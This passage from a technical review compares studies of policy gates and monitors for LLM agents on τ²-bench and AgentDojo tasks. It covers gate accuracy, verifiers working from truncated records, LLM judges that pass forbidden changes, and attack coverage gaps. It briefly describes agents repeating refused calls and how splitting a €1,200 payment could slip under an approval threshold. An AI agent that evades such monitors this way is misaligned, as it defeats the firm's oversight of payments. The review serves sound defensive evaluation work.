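With the gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs per condition. The 95% interval for the gain is 4.0 to 21.2 points. The gain was almost the same, 12.3 points, in a replication with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks, up from 8%.

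The benchmark's scoring helps explain the gain. If a customer has no right to cancel, the correct final state is an unchanged booking, so a forbidden cancellation fails the run, and blocking it may be enough for the run to succeed. In one such task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while those without succeeded at most once in 16. On the 26 tasks where a gate refused something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

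The gates varied widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution and found that all 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. They credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. Yet removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. These figures have no confidence intervals, so each gate's contribution is uncertain.

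Success for gpt-5.2, a stronger model, also rose with the gates, from 61.2% to 71.6%. Nobody has replicated this result, and the interval for the gain has a lower bound of 0.4 percentage points. The gates seem to have made the model worse on three tasks.

The team wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, so the gates may do worse on new tasks. The gates also allow a call if their code crashes. This avoids needless refusals in a benchmark, but a payments monitor should block the call.

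### Gates with no clear effect

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested gates on the same 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Two agents, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1, attempted each task three times under four conditions, for 2,160 runs in total. A separate copy of gpt-4.1-mini checked each proposed database change in three of the conditions:

1. No check.
2. The verifier records its objection, and the change goes ahead.
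3. The agent revises the change up to twice, and the last version goes ahead regardless.
4. The agent revises the change up to twice, and the system ends the run if the verifier still objects.

Only the fourth condition can block anything. Im counted a change as forbidden if the task's reference solution contained no changes. Without a check, forbidden changes occurred in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs.

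Im compared the first and fourth conditions and found no significant effect after correcting for eight tests. The most favourable result was for gpt-4.1-mini on airline tasks, where a forbidden change occurred only without the gate in 11 pairs of runs and only with it in 4. The least favourable was for gpt-4.1 on retail tasks, where the decision about whether to make a change was correct only without the gate in 17 pairs and only with it in 4. Each comparison involved only 120 or 150 pairs, so the tests could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

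The gate ended only 15 of the 540 runs in the fourth condition. Some of its objections were mistaken because the verifier received a shortened record of the conversation, which contained the last 20 messages, cut to 800 characters each, or only the last eight if the total was too long. In one retail run, the order's status was at character 950 of a tool result and was cut off. The verifier rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed the status, and the system ended the run. In another, the customer's login had dropped out of the record, so the verifier rejected valid requests until the agent gave up.

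In retail, 59.4% of tool results exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% for the airline. This is consistent with the worse results in retail, but the size of the effect is unknown because Im did not correct the record and repeat the test.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Sah and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B | gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5.2 | gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-4.1 |
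| Main tasks | τ-bench airline and retail | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench airline and retail |
| Who decides | The agent's own model | Fixed code | gpt-4.1-mini |
| Main evidence | The plan and the proposed action | The call and the database | The policy and a shortened conversation |
| After a refusal | Revise, then accept the third version | Return the reason and continue | Revise twice, then end the run |
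| Effect on success | Between −3.4 and +0.6 points | +12.4 points for gpt-4o-mini | No significant change |

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures. The figure of under 5% counts only safe completions, while the 42.0% counts every run that ended with the right database, even if the agent skipped a required confirmation. The last row of the table avoids this problem for the first two studies by using completed tasks for both. Im's measure is different again because it covers only whether the agent was right to make a change, not the change itself.

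The agents' ability probably explains little of the difference in results. Without gates, gpt-4o-mini completed 29.6% of its airline tasks, close to GLM-4-9B's 28.7%. The much stronger gpt-5.2 also improved with gates. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, so they are only roughly comparable.

The type of task matters more. Retail tools in τ²-bench already refuse many forbidden changes, so a gate has little left to prevent. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a bug blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. This is consistent with Im's retail results, but it does not explain why only one of the studies found a clear improvement on airline tasks.

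The best explanation for the airline results is that a fixed check can read the booking itself, so neither a customer's false claim nor a long conversation affects it. The other two studies relied on language models that read text about the booking. But the fixed checks also targeted specific mistakes that agents make on these tasks and returned a precise reason for each refusal. None of the three studies compared fixed code with a language model on the same agent and tasks, so the contribution of each advantage is unknown.

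For the firm, the fixed checks are the closest match. The daily cap and the list of payees depend on records that code can read, and a bank will usually carry out any well-formed transfer.

### Helping the agent recover

The reason given for a refusal may affect what the agent does next. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents that received only a refusal often repeated the same call. Feedback on the refusal reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models. The share of refused actions that the agent later carried out legitimately rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. A low share is not always bad, because some refused actions have no legitimate version. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, but the difference could be due to chance.

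*MENTOR* (2026) goes further and suggests an exact call that the rules would allow, either a missing earlier step or a repaired version of the refused call. Suggesting a missing step helps the firm's agent if that step is a request for approval. Repairs are riskier because the nearest permitted version of an unapproved €1,200 payment is one of €1,000, and the agent could then send the other €200 separately. The firm should therefore write the suggestions for its approval threshold by hand.

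How much guidance helps also depends on the model. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) counts only tasks completed without any loss of protection. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly every task even when the monitor only blocked bad actions, while other models needed trusted guidance to find a permitted route.

### Deciding which completions were safe

Counting safe completions requires someone to judge each run, and firms often give this job to a language model. Im tested several such judges against two people who labelled 120 of the runs. The people confirmed 11 forbidden changes and found 55 runs that were correct in every respect:

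| Evaluator | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Correct runs it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule: did a change occur only if the task needed one? | 0 | 2 |
| τ²-bench's own scorer | 0 | 9 |

The simple rule did well here, but it would accept a €1,200 payment to the wrong supplier, because it checks only that a payment was due and that one went out. Of the 29 wrong decisions it missed, 25 were changes with the wrong content or timing. A scorer that compares final databases would catch the wrong supplier but can give full credit for a change somebody had already revoked.

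People find the judgement difficult as well. The two annotators agreed on whether a run complied with the policy in only 65% of cases, and in 74% after they clarified the criterion. A reported rate of safe completion can therefore depend heavily on who or what scored the runs.

### Operations outside the test

*Matoi* (Wang, 2026) shows how the choice of tasks can affect a result. The system reuses an earlier analysis of a call's effects if the relevant facts have not changed. Wang tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks by replaying the benchmark's scripted plans, without a language model. Matoi could represent the complete plan for 5 of the 16 user tasks and 7 of the 9 attacks.

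Of the other user tasks, four only read data, four involved scheduled payments, two changed a password or other user details, and one mixed a transfer with unsupported changes. The two missing attacks also required a scheduled payment or a password change. These omissions are serious for a payments team because a scheduled payment can repeat every month and a new password can lock the firm out of its account.

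On the tasks it covered, Matoi made all five legitimate payments. It also refused all 35 combinations of the seven attacks with the five users' permissions. Wang includes the omitted tasks in the coverage figures, but a less careful report could drop them and claim a perfect score. What would happen to them in practice depends on the monitor's default. If reading data needs no permission and the other results carry over, the totals would be:

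| Treatment of unsupported changes | User tasks completed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the count | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 |
| Refuse them | 9 of 16 | 9 of 9 |
| Allow them | 16 of 16 | 7 of 9 |

A firm that needs all 16 tasks cannot get the perfect score in the first row. Until somebody extends the monitor, it has to accept either seven unfinished tasks or two successful attacks.

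The totals make even the covered tasks look harder than they were. All seven attacks sent money to the same account, which was not on any of the five users' lists, so an ordinary check of the recipient would have stopped every one. One of the five user tasks also counted as complete from the start. The task was to pay 5 to Spotify, but the benchmark checked for a payment of 50 to somebody else that was already in the account history. It was therefore credited as complete in 7 of the 35 attack runs, although Matoi had made no payments in any of them.

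Selecting tasks with many of the errors a defence targets can also inflate its benefit. Reddy and colleagues' gates gained 30.0 points on eight such tasks, compared with 12.4 points on all 50. The firm can avoid both problems by listing every operation its bank credentials allow, including standing orders and password changes, and testing each one whether or not the monitor supports it.
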